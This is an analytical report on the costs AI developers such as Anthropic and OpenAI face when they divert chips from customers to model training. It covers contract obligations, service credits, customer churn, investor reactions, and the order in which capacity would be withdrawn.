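In a shortage, a company is already turning customers away, so every chip it moves to training costs it sales. Anthropic seems to have been close to this position for much of 2026. Parekh quotes *The Information*'s judgment that every server Anthropic switched on sooner "could be wildly profitable", which would hardly be true if the company had idle chips.

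In a glut, by contrast, a company with more chips than its customers can use loses no sales by training on the surplus. It gives up only what someone else would have paid to rent those chips, which is nothing if its lease forbids subletting or nobody wants them. Competition would also reduce the revenue from serving customers, since developers with idle chips have reason to cut prices. Some of this has already happened at Anthropic, which estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned.

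Anthropic's commitments could turn a shortage of capacity into a surplus. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of payments fall due by the end of September 2027, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's computing bill was $9.9 billion and its revenue was $17.0 billion. Some of the payments will buy equipment that lasts for years, so comparing them with the computing bill overstates the growth in capacity. Still, sales must keep rising quickly for the new chips to be fully used, and revenue growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

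A company whose sales disappointed would be in financial trouble, with huge payments due on idle chips, but it could use those chips to train a very large model and give up almost no revenue. A company that is doing well can also have idle chips, on a smaller scale, because new capacity arrives a whole data center at a time while demand grows more gradually. In the weeks before customers fill a new site, a training run there displaces hardly any sales.

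## What customers and suppliers are owed when capacity is withdrawn

Moving chips from customers to a training run can break contracts as well as lose sales. What the company owes depends on what it promised. Most users of AI models have no right to a fixed amount of computing, and a developer can reduce their service without paying them anything. Some customers have paid to reserve capacity, and cutting them off would probably be a breach of contract. Cloud companies that rent out whole clusters of chips for years usually make the firmest promises.

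### Free users and subscribers

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have their own version. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that it will run without interruption. Its liability to a user is limited to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. In theory a free user could claim up to $100, but OpenAI doesn't break a promise to that user when it answers slowly or turns requests away while its chips train a model.

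OpenAI's paying subscribers can cancel whenever they like, but they get no refund unless the law requires one or OpenAI discontinues the service. OpenAI must give 30 days' notice before it raises a subscription price, so that subscribers can leave first. The terms set no notice period for lowering usage limits, even though a subscriber who gets half as much use for the same fee pays twice as much per request.

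Anthropic also states its usage limits as wide ranges. In August 2025 it added weekly limits to its paid plans, on top of the existing limits for each five-hour period. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* reports that the $20 monthly plan came with an estimated 40 to 80 hours a week of the Sonnet 4 model, and the $100 plan with 140 to 280 hours. Part of each range reflects differences in use, since a long, complicated task uses more computing per hour than a short one. Even so, Anthropic could tighten the limits considerably and stay within its published estimates.

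### Pay-as-you-go and priority service

Businesses mostly use models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Many pay for each token. The developer sets a rate limit, which caps the number of requests or tokens a customer may use per minute but doesn't guarantee that the customer can always use that much. If the developer turns a request away, the customer isn't charged for it and usually has no further claim.

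The Services Agreement that OpenAI issued to business customers in May 2025 contains no promise of capacity or speed. OpenAI warrants only that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. OpenAI may change the service, but must notify the customer if a change materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, found the same right to leave in the version dated January 2026, which was still in force in October. A business that loses capacity this way can leave but can't require OpenAI to restore the capacity.

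Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API and business products, give it more freedom to suspend service. According to the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic may suspend a customer if serving it "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services", or if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to serve that customer. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses in either case.

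If Anthropic diverted chips and had to rent replacements at short notice, its costs would rise. A customer could reasonably argue that the cost clause doesn't cover this, because the clause is meant for increases outside Anthropic's control and Anthropic would have caused this one itself. The supplier clause is easier to apply. If a cloud company took chips back from Anthropic, Anthropic could pass the loss of service on to its customers without owing them compensation.

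OpenAI customers can pay extra per token for faster service, called Fast mode (formerly priority processing). OpenAI sets speed targets for GPT-5.6 and earlier models, and its *Fast mode FAQ* explains that some enterprise agreements provide service credits when it misses them. OpenAI makes no promise about speed for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. In rare instances, it may also move requests to standard service if Fast mode is performing badly and a customer's traffic is growing too quickly. So OpenAI could slow GPT-6 Astra for Fast mode customers without owing them credits, although they would presumably soon stop paying extra.

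### Reserved throughput

Customers who can't risk a slowdown can reserve throughput by paying in advance for a set number of tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers this for older models, with a minimum purchase of 30 days and a promise of 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. OpenAI compares this with 99.5% for pay-as-you-go service, or about three and a half hours of downtime.

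OpenAI also promises speed. For GPT-5.5, the median request must receive more than 50 tokens per second, measured over five-minute periods, 99% of the time. OpenAI can therefore slow these customers below that speed for about seven hours in a 30-day month, which is far too little for a training run that lasts weeks.

For GPT-5.6 and later models, customers reserve an amount of spending instead. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* gives the example of a business that reserves $2 a minute, or $86,400 over 30 days. The business can use up to $2 worth of tokens in any minute, at list prices, even at peak demand. It pays normal rates for anything above that.

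In both cases the customer has bought tokens rather than particular chips. OpenAI can produce the tokens in any data center that runs the model, and during a diversion it can protect reserved customers by taking capacity from everyone else. It would have to break its promise only if the remaining fleet were too small to cover all the reservations at once. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of its fleet reserved customers use, but a company would have to plan badly or divert a very large share of its chips to run that short.

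### What a 30-day failure would cost

Suppose a business reserves 100 units of GPT-5.5 on Scale Tier. Each unit provides 50,000 tokens per minute and costs $750 a day, so the business pays $75,000 a day, or $2.25 million for 30 days. If the chips serving this reservation earn $9 per H100-hour, the average estimated for Anthropic, the reservation uses about 350 H100s. At $2.60, the estimate for OpenAI in late 2025, it uses about 1,200.

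OpenAI now moves all of these chips to a training run, and the customer gets nothing for the full 30 days. The service credit depends on the customer's agreement. Cloud companies often set credits in steps, with a larger share of the monthly bill for a longer failure, so the table shows three levels. It also shows two cases in which the customer claims damages. In the first, OpenAI refunds the fee and covers the extra cost of buying the same service from a competitor, assumed to be 30% more expensive. In the second, OpenAI pays the usual maximum under its agreement, which is the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. This case assumes the customer had held the same reservation all year.

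| Outcome | OpenAI pays or credits | Left of the $2.25 million fee |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of 10% | $0.23 million | $2.03 million |
| Credit of 25% | $0.56 million | $1.69 million |
| Credit of 100% | $2.25 million | nothing |
| Refund plus the extra cost of a competitor's service | $2.93 million | a loss of $0.68 million |
| Damages at the 12-month limit | $27.4 million | a loss of $25.1 million |

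With a 10% credit, OpenAI would keep 90% of the fee and have the chips for its own use. A credit that size is reasonable compensation for an hour's outage, but would do little to deter a company from withdrawing service for a month. A customer that had paid $2.25 million and received no service would demand a full refund, and the main question would be what more it could claim.

Credits and refunds shouldn't be added to forgone revenue, because forgone revenue already includes the money they return. Only payments above the fee are an extra cost, and these are likely to be small across a whole diversion. Moving 100,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days gives up about $650 million in sales at $9 an hour. If a tenth of those chips had served reserved customers, covering a 30% price difference for those customers would add about $20 million.

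### Whether a deliberate cut counts as an outage

A promise of 99.9% availability normally covers downtime regardless of its cause, so a customer would get the same credit whether the provider withdrew capacity deliberately or a cooling system broke. But OpenAI's Services Agreement excuses either side from liability only for failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control, such as earthquakes and power failures. That exception wouldn't protect OpenAI if it withdrew capacity to train a model, because the decision is within its control. The agreement also lets OpenAI suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or to deal with a security emergency, but not because it needs chips.

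Deliberately withholding reserved capacity would therefore probably breach the contract. A customer can end the agreement if OpenAI commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of receiving written notice. If OpenAI restored service after four weeks, it would have fixed the breach before anyone could terminate on this ground. In a 90-day run, a customer who gave written notice on the first day could leave after 30 days.

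The customer could also claim damages, but the agreement excludes lost profits, so a business whose own product stopped working couldn't recover the sales it missed. Total damages can't exceed the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas reports the same two limits in Anthropic's terms for business customers.

OpenAI's liability limits don't apply to gross negligence or "willful misconduct", and the agreement doesn't define either term. Diverting chips to a training run is certainly willful, but it's much less clear that it's misconduct. Companies sometimes break contracts deliberately when paying compensation is cheaper than performing, and courts generally treat this as an ordinary breach. If OpenAI told customers that its chips had failed when it was using them to train a model, it could face fraud claims, and customers could argue that the limits no longer applied.

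Enforcing these rights would also be slow. Customers must first spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally, then go to private arbitration individually, because the agreement rules out class actions. OpenAI would almost certainly finish a 90-day run before any arbitrator ruled. Legal claims could make a diversion more expensive afterward, but they are unlikely to stop it.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue is under contract

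Much of Anthropic's revenue carries no long-term commitment. Kahn reports from the prospectus that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are sales under contract but not yet delivered. That is less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. If Anthropic delivers the $10.8 billion evenly over two years (the actual schedule may be quite different), it comes to $1.35 billion a quarter, or about 8% of third-quarter revenue.

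Even this $10.8 billion doesn't necessarily give customers a right to chips at a particular time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) notes that the timing of the revenue depends on customers' usage. A business that has agreed to spend $10 million in a year may spend most of it in December, and Anthropic could tighten that business's rate limit in June without necessarily breaking the contract.

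According to Kahn, Anthropic offers enterprise customers lower token prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make Anthropic's income more predictable, but they also give it more to lose by failing those customers. Suppose a customer has agreed to spend $10 million a year for three years, and Anthropic cuts it off after six months for a 90-day training run. Anthropic loses about $2.5 million in sales during the run. If the customer can treat the cutoff as a breach and terminate the contract, Anthropic loses the full $25 million remaining at the cutoff.

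Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must immediately pay the rest of its minimum commitment when the agreement ends, unless it terminates "for cause". A customer that leaves because OpenAI failed to fix a breach clearly has cause. It is less clear whether a customer has cause if it uses its right to leave after a reduction in service. OpenAI could demand years of committed spending on a service it had just made worse, and that risk would discourage some customers from leaving.

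### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic has committed far more money to its suppliers than its customers have committed to it. Rijo reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 80 times the $10.8 billion that customers had contracted for in June. Many of Anthropic's commitments are take-or-pay, meaning it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

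The table gives the terms of four large agreements. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those for SpaceX come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | What happens if Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays any shortfall below the minimum |
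| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

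The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion total. Anthropic would not have to pay the full total in every case. The SpaceX agreements, for example, could end in 2027 with most of their $120.5 billion unspent.

Under the terms in the table, Anthropic pays no more when it moves chips from customers to a training run. If the move reduced revenue, the bills would be harder to pay. But Sean puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion, almost twice the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027, so the company could lose a quarter's revenue and still pay its suppliers.

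A contract could restrict how a tenant uses rented chips, and a supplier that competes with Anthropic might want such a rule. The reported terms of these four agreements mostly concern price, duration and cancellation. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be unable to reassign the chips that serve customers who buy through the cloud companies' own platforms. For other chips, a supplier has little commercial reason to care whether its tenant is serving customers or training a model.

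### The 90-day notice clause

SpaceX both rents out chips and trains its own models, so it might want to take chips back from customers. It first rented computing to Anthropic in May 2026, for $1.25 billion a month, and after three months either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It added that either side could cancel "without adverse contractual consequences".

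The two companies have since expanded the arrangement. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that SpaceX has a similar arrangement with Google, which pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

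From 2027, SpaceX will be able to take back chips from Anthropic for a training run without breaking any promise or owing damages or credits. It would give up the rent, which comes to about $9.3 billion over 90 days at the full rate if it took back all the chips. If SpaceX gave notice in early January, it would get the first chips back in early April and finish a 90-day run on them in early July.

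SpaceX may not need to use its legal right to take its chips back, because it didn't rent them all out. Willison (2026) quotes its May prospectus, which describes Grok 5 as being in training at Colossus II, one of the sites that also serves Anthropic. SpaceX also has a strong financial reason to leave the rented chips with its customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that renting computing to these two companies brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

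The same clause is a risk for Anthropic. It could lose a large block of chips on three months' notice, for reasons unrelated to its own plans, and would then have to take capacity from its customers or its researchers. That would make any training run that took chips from customers more expensive, because Anthropic would have fewer left to serve them.

### Why a cloud company is more tightly bound

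A cloud customer may rent a reserved instance, which is a single server paid for in advance, or a cluster of servers with fast connections between them. Either way, the customer has bought the use of machines, so the cloud company can't honor the contract by getting the same work done elsewhere. A developer that sells tokens can withdraw a tenth of its chips and spread the effect over millions of users by answering a little more slowly or lowering everyone's usage limits. But if a cloud company withdraws a tenth of the chips in a customer's cluster, the customer will notice immediately, and a large training job running on those chips may stop.

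The cloud company also has more to lose on each contract. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic averages $11 billion a year. If Amazon took back all the chips for 90 days to train its own model, it would lose about $2.7 billion in rent. That also looks like a material breach, and if Amazon didn't fix it in time, Anthropic could cancel a contract with roughly $100 billion remaining. A developer that sells tokens rarely has so much to lose from a single customer, and its pay-as-you-go customers can leave at any time anyway.

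Damages could be much larger too. Anthropic earns perhaps seven times the rent for each hour of serving, so losing a cluster would cost it far more than the rent it pays Amazon. Contracts between companies often exclude lost profits, as OpenAI's does. But a tenant that spends billions a year has the bargaining power to negotiate an exception and can afford to go to court.

The threat to cancel is weaker when chips are scarce, as they were for much of 2026. Anthropic would struggle to replace Amazon's capacity, so it might prefer to keep the contract and demand compensation. A cloud company that wants chips for itself can also deliver new ones late, which is cheaper than taking back those it has already delivered. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule, and Sean notes that Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft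 hasn't delivered. If Microsoft kept a new block for its own training run, it would risk losing the rent on that block, but Anthropic would have no customers on those chips to cut off.

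## How customers and investors react when capacity is cut

Most customers can leave at short notice and are owed little if the service gets worse, so a company that diverts chips faces a greater risk from losing customers than from paying damages. A training run lasts weeks or months, but the revenue from a customer who leaves for good is lost for years. Even a few departures could cost the company more than the sales it loses during the run.

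### Estimating the lasting loss

The basic estimate multiplies three numbers:

lasting loss = share of customers lost × yearly margin from all customers × years they would have stayed

The share is best weighted by spending, since losing one large business can matter more than losing a thousand subscribers. Revenue in later years also needs to be discounted, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today.

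When a customer leaves, the company's lasting loss is what the customer paid beyond the cost of service rather than the full revenue, because over several years the company can give that customer's chips to someone else or rent fewer of them.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Serving customers costs about 15% of that, and commissions to cloud companies might take another 18%, which would leave a margin of about $45 billion a year. This estimate assumes that the customers who leave would otherwise have stayed three more years, and that Anthropic discounts future money at 15% a year, which makes three years of margin worth about 2.3 times one year's. The table compares a low loss rate of 1% with a high one of 5%.

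| | 1% of customers leave | 5% of customers leave |
|---|---|---|
| They come back after three months | $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| They stay away, and would have spent the same amount each year | $1.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
| They stay away, and would have spent half as much again each year | $1.6 billion | $7.8 billion |

By comparison, diverting 100,000 H100-equivalents (about a seventh of the chips that served Anthropic's customers in the third quarter) for 30 days would cost about $650 million in sales. If the diversion also caused 0.6% of customers to leave for good, that would cost as much again, assuming they would otherwise have kept spending the same amount.

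Losing customers can also slow growth, because they would have recommended the product to others. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would replace a 5% loss in about 12 days. Revenue would still be lower than if those customers had stayed. That gap would last if growth comes mainly from existing customers who spend more and bring in new ones, but it should close if growth comes mainly from better models and new data centers.

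Customer departures could reduce revenue much less during a chip shortage. While a company is turning customers away, it can sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else almost immediately.

### What would settle the loss rate

A company could measure the loss rate by comparing customers whose service it cut with similar customers whose service it left alone. Anthropic had a good opportunity to do this in the spring of 2026, when it limited subscribers' use at the busiest hours, which fell during the working day in Europe and the Americas but late at night in Japan. If cancellations rose more in London than in Tokyo, the difference would be a fair estimate of how many customers the limits drove away.

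Outsiders would need Anthropic's retention records to make that comparison. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, said user retention and contract length would show where Anthropic earns its money. Without those figures, the best evidence comes from times when customers lost capacity or a model they wanted.

### Anthropic's peak-hour limits

Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand in the spring of 2026. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic made use between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time count for more of a subscriber's allowance, to encourage people to work at other times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own usage limits, which gave subscribers an obvious alternative.

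Few customers seem to have left Anthropic. Ramp, a company that makes expense-management software, tracks how many of its business customers pay each AI developer. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that the share paying Anthropic rose to 34.4% in April while the share paying OpenAI fell to 32.3%, putting Anthropic ahead for the first time. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion by late May.

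This is limited evidence because Anthropic had to ration when its product was very popular, and it might have grown faster with enough chips. VentureBeat listed limited computing power among the threats to Anthropic's new lead. The limits also applied to subscriptions, which bring in only about a fifth of revenue, and Ramp's measure counts a business as a customer whether it spends $20 a month or $2 million. A company that took chips away from customers when demand was weaker could lose many more of them.

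Anthropic was also willing to pay a lot to end the limits, which it lifted in early May after agreeing to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX for up to $1.25 billion a month. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signaled that he would rather lose customers in the short term than buy too much computing power. He evidently didn't want to keep losing them once chips were available. The rental probably also helped with research and later growth, so its price doesn't show how much the limits alone were costing Anthropic.

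### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost all access to its two most advanced models. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic assured customers that its other models would remain available, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

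The most detailed measurements come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares developers' shares of the text users sent through the service each week. The table shows the figures for Anthropic and GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic's traffic is its share multiplied by the total.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic, in trillions of tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic, in trillions of tokens | GLM's share |
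|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released and withdrawn) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points in two weeks, measured from the week of Fable 5's release, when many people were trying it for the first time. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of that share. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic grew by almost a quarter.

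Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would surely have won some customers even without the withdrawal. GLM gained more than twice as much share as Anthropic lost, so it must have taken customers from other developers as well.

Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by about 5% from the second week to the fourth, and the high loss rate in the example is based on that drop. OpenRouter's users can switch models very easily, so most of Anthropic's customers would probably leave at a lower rate in the same circumstances. The research firm Forrester, which *Quantitative Analysis* also cites, judged that the direct loss was limited because businesses had only three days to build Fable 5 into their work before it disappeared.

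### How much the withdrawal slowed Anthropic's growth

Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the withdrawal, but has since recovered. Hammond doesn't quantify the hit but says annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

Fable 5's later sales suggest that the direct loss was small. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that the model accounted for 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic earned about $2.4 billion during the 19-day withdrawal, and 11.4% of that is about $280 million. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have used another Claude model. It could have been larger if the withdrawal interrupted unusually heavy use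 just after the release, or if Fable 5's new restrictions reduced its sales in July.

Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 could have contributed only by driving customers away after it ended. The withdrawal took place almost entirely in the last 19 days of the second quarter, and customers could use the model from the first day of the third. Sales lost in June also lowered second-quarter revenue, which makes third-quarter growth look higher.

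Ramp's data show no sign that this happened on a large scale. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5% in July, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a further rise to 43.8% in August.

The slowdown also has many other possible explanations. Businesses were already questioning their AI bills before the withdrawal. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), published on June 2, cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40% of companies using AI reported cost savings below 10%. Ramp found that the average price of AI fell by 41% between March and late summer, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. In August, the 1% of businesses that spend the most on AI per employee cut that spending by about 10%, perhaps partly because engineers were on vacation.

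Competition also hurt Anthropic. Hammond reports that OpenAI's revenue jumped after it released the cheaper GPT-5.6 in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames customers' dislike of several Opus models and their concerns about the data Anthropic retains from Fable users. With so many causes, no one can say how much of the slowdown came from customers who left over the withdrawal, but it was probably a small part.

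Diverting chips to a training run would test customers' loyalty more than the June shutdown did, because customers would have only Anthropic to blame for the lost service. In June the government was to blame, and *Quantitative Analysis* found that sympathy for Anthropic on the forums Hacker News and Reddit was highest on the day the company disabled the models. Opinion turned against Anthropic over the following weeks. By July 2, after Fable 5 had returned with weekly usage caps and plans for extra charges, criticism of Anthropic's business strategy exceeded anger at the government.

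### Companies that kept chips for themselves

Microsoft has come closest to stating what it gives up when it keeps chips for its own use. It sells computing power to customers through its cloud service, Azure, and also needs chips for its Copilot assistants and research. Azure's revenue grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025. On the January 28, 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said growth "would have been over 40" if Azure had received every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters (Microsoft, 2026). Fortune (2026) overstated this as well above 39%.

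Microsoft's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cloud sales it gave up. Azure belongs to a division with total revenue of $32.9 billion that quarter, so Azure's revenue a year earlier was at most about $24 billion, and each percentage point of growth was worth at most about $240 million. If Azure would otherwise have grown 41%, Microsoft gave up less than half a billion dollars of cloud sales in the quarter. It also earned money from the Copilots that used many of those chips, so the net cost was lower.

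Hood said Microsoft assigns new chips first to the Copilots, then to research and product development, and gives Azure the rest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said Microsoft tries to maximize the long-term value of all its customers, not just Azure's, and that "compute is also R&D". But Hood said efficiency gains had also allowed Microsoft to move some existing capacity to Azure during the quarter and sell it.

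EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports an interview in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that DeepMind's research has first claim on Google's computing power, and called this "forgoing short-term revenues". Pichai gave no figure, so the lost revenue could be trivial or run to billions of dollars. Google Cloud's revenue still grew 82% in the year to the second quarter, and Google rented short-term capacity to help some of its customers.

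Analysts at SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that Google Cloud had won a fight with DeepMind over computing quotas, according to 博阳 (2026), in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, a Tencent News report. They based this partly on the departure of several leading researchers. Pichai spoke two months later and had good reason to reassure the researchers who remained. The policy may have changed in between, or DeepMind may have first claim in principle but still get less than it wants.

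Google also limited Meta's use of its Gemini models in June because it didn't have enough capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Meta builds its own models and can buy from Google's competitors, so Google risked losing a large customer.

A company can keep its customers happy by stopping its other experiments to make room for a big training run, but it may lose the researchers who would have designed its next model. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher. Clark, Woo and colleagues report in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (2026) that Google later cut the computing power of one of Shazeer's teams in favor of another project, and that Shazeer left for OpenAI soon afterward.

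### Companies that moved chips toward customers

SpaceX gave up the most chips. Alderson reports that it leased about 220,000 GPUs to Anthropic and 110,000 to Google, including much of the capacity it had intended for Grok. In about 18 months, the rent would cover the roughly $40 billion cost of building the data centers, before operating costs. Alderson suspects that demand for Grok had fallen short of SpaceX's plans, in which case SpaceX gave up some training but few of its own customers.

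*OpenAI Killed a $1 Billion Disney Deal to Free Up GPUs* (Reyes, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video-generation app, on March 24, 2026, to free up chips. The closure also ended a planned three-year, $1 billion agreement with Disney. Sora had earned only $2.1 million from in-app purchases. Reyes cites an analyst's estimate that Sora cost $15 million a day at its peak, and a more cautious estimate of $1 million a day.

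The higher estimate is hard to believe. At its assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $15 million a day would pay for about 310,000 GPUs, more than a third of OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025. At $1 million a day, Sora used about 21,000 GPUs, only about an eighth of what Run A needs for 90 days.

Reyes assumes that the chips went to better-paying customers, which is plausible but not established. OpenAI reassigned the Sora team to research on simulating the physical world for robotics, and some of the chips may have gone with the team. In either case, OpenAI was willing to disappoint Sora's users and an important partner to free chips that brought in almost no revenue. This is weak evidence of whether it would do the same to customers who pay well.

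No company in these cases is known to have taken chips from well-paying customers for a training run. Microsoft and Google mostly held back new chips from cloud customers who wanted more. A customer waiting for extra capacity may get it elsewhere, but its existing service continues, so it has less reason to move everything. Microsoft's and Google's decisions show that companies will accept slower growth for the sake of research, but not that they would cut off existing customers.

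### How investors react

Microsoft's shares fell more than 5% in after-hours trading on the day of Hood's remarks, even though revenue and profit beat forecasts (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%*, 2026). At Microsoft's valuation, a 5% fall removes far more market value than a few hundred million dollars of forgone Azure sales.

How Microsoft divided its chips does not explain the whole fall. On the call, Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said investors were worried that spending on data centers was rising faster than expected while Azure was growing a little more slowly. Another analyst pointed out that OpenAI accounted for 45% of the sales Microsoft had under contract. Hood gave her explanation partly to persuade investors that Azure's growth depended on where Microsoft put its chips and that customers still wanted more.

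Anthropic's investors have also reacted to slower growth. Mowshowitz cites prediction markets in which the company's implied value fell about 4% on early reports of its third-quarter revenue. At the $2 trillion valuation investors expected in August, that would be $80 billion, more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

If Anthropic had given up $650 million of third-quarter sales by diverting 100,000 chips to training for a month, its growth would have been 41% instead of 47%. Investors who didn't know the reason might have taken the slower growth as a sign of weakening demand and lowered their valuation of the company by far more than $650 million.

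Investors don't necessarily want companies to train more. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and its shares jumped, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have liked the prospect of lower spending or more chips for customers, or they may have thought the delay made accidents or government intervention less likely. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

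A lower share price makes it harder to attract staff who take part of their pay in stock, but it costs a company cash only when it sells shares, so the timing of a diversion matters. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it joined the stock market on November 19, the largest initial offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If it had sold the same number of shares at a 4% lower price, it would have raised about $3.2 billion less. Now that it has the money, it can more easily afford a disappointing quarter.

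## Which capacity a company would give up first, and the total bill

A company that wants chips for a training run would first take those that earn nothing, and leave the customers who pay most or hold the firmest contracts until last. In the central estimate below, a company like Anthropic takes 240,000 chips out of its serving fleet in this order for 90 days and gives up $1.1 billion of sales. It would give up $4.7 billion if it took the same number evenly from all customers.

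### The order

The table describes Anthropic at the end of December 2026, with about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 million for research and 1.3 million serving customers, the latter each earning an average of $9 an hour. That average still looks right for the autumn. Sacra puts annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, when the fleet had reached perhaps 3.8 million. If 27% of those chips served customers, each earned just under $9 an hour.

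| Capacity, in the order a company would take it | Size in H100-equivalents | Lost sales per H100-hour | How long the company can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | 3.5 million | none | months, at the expense of later models |
| New data centers not yet open to customers | 0.4–0.9 million on average over 90 days | $0–$9, centrally $4.50 | weeks or months |
| Serving chips idle at night | 130,000 on average | none | a few hours at a time |
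| Batch jobs | 65,000 | none if delayed, $9.50 if canceled | hours |
| Free users | 130,000 | almost none at first | weeks |
| Subscribers | 520,000 | up to $4.70 | about a month before many can cancel |
| Pay-as-you-go customers | 325,000 | $19 | days |
| Reserved capacity | 130,000 | $19, plus any damages | hours per month |

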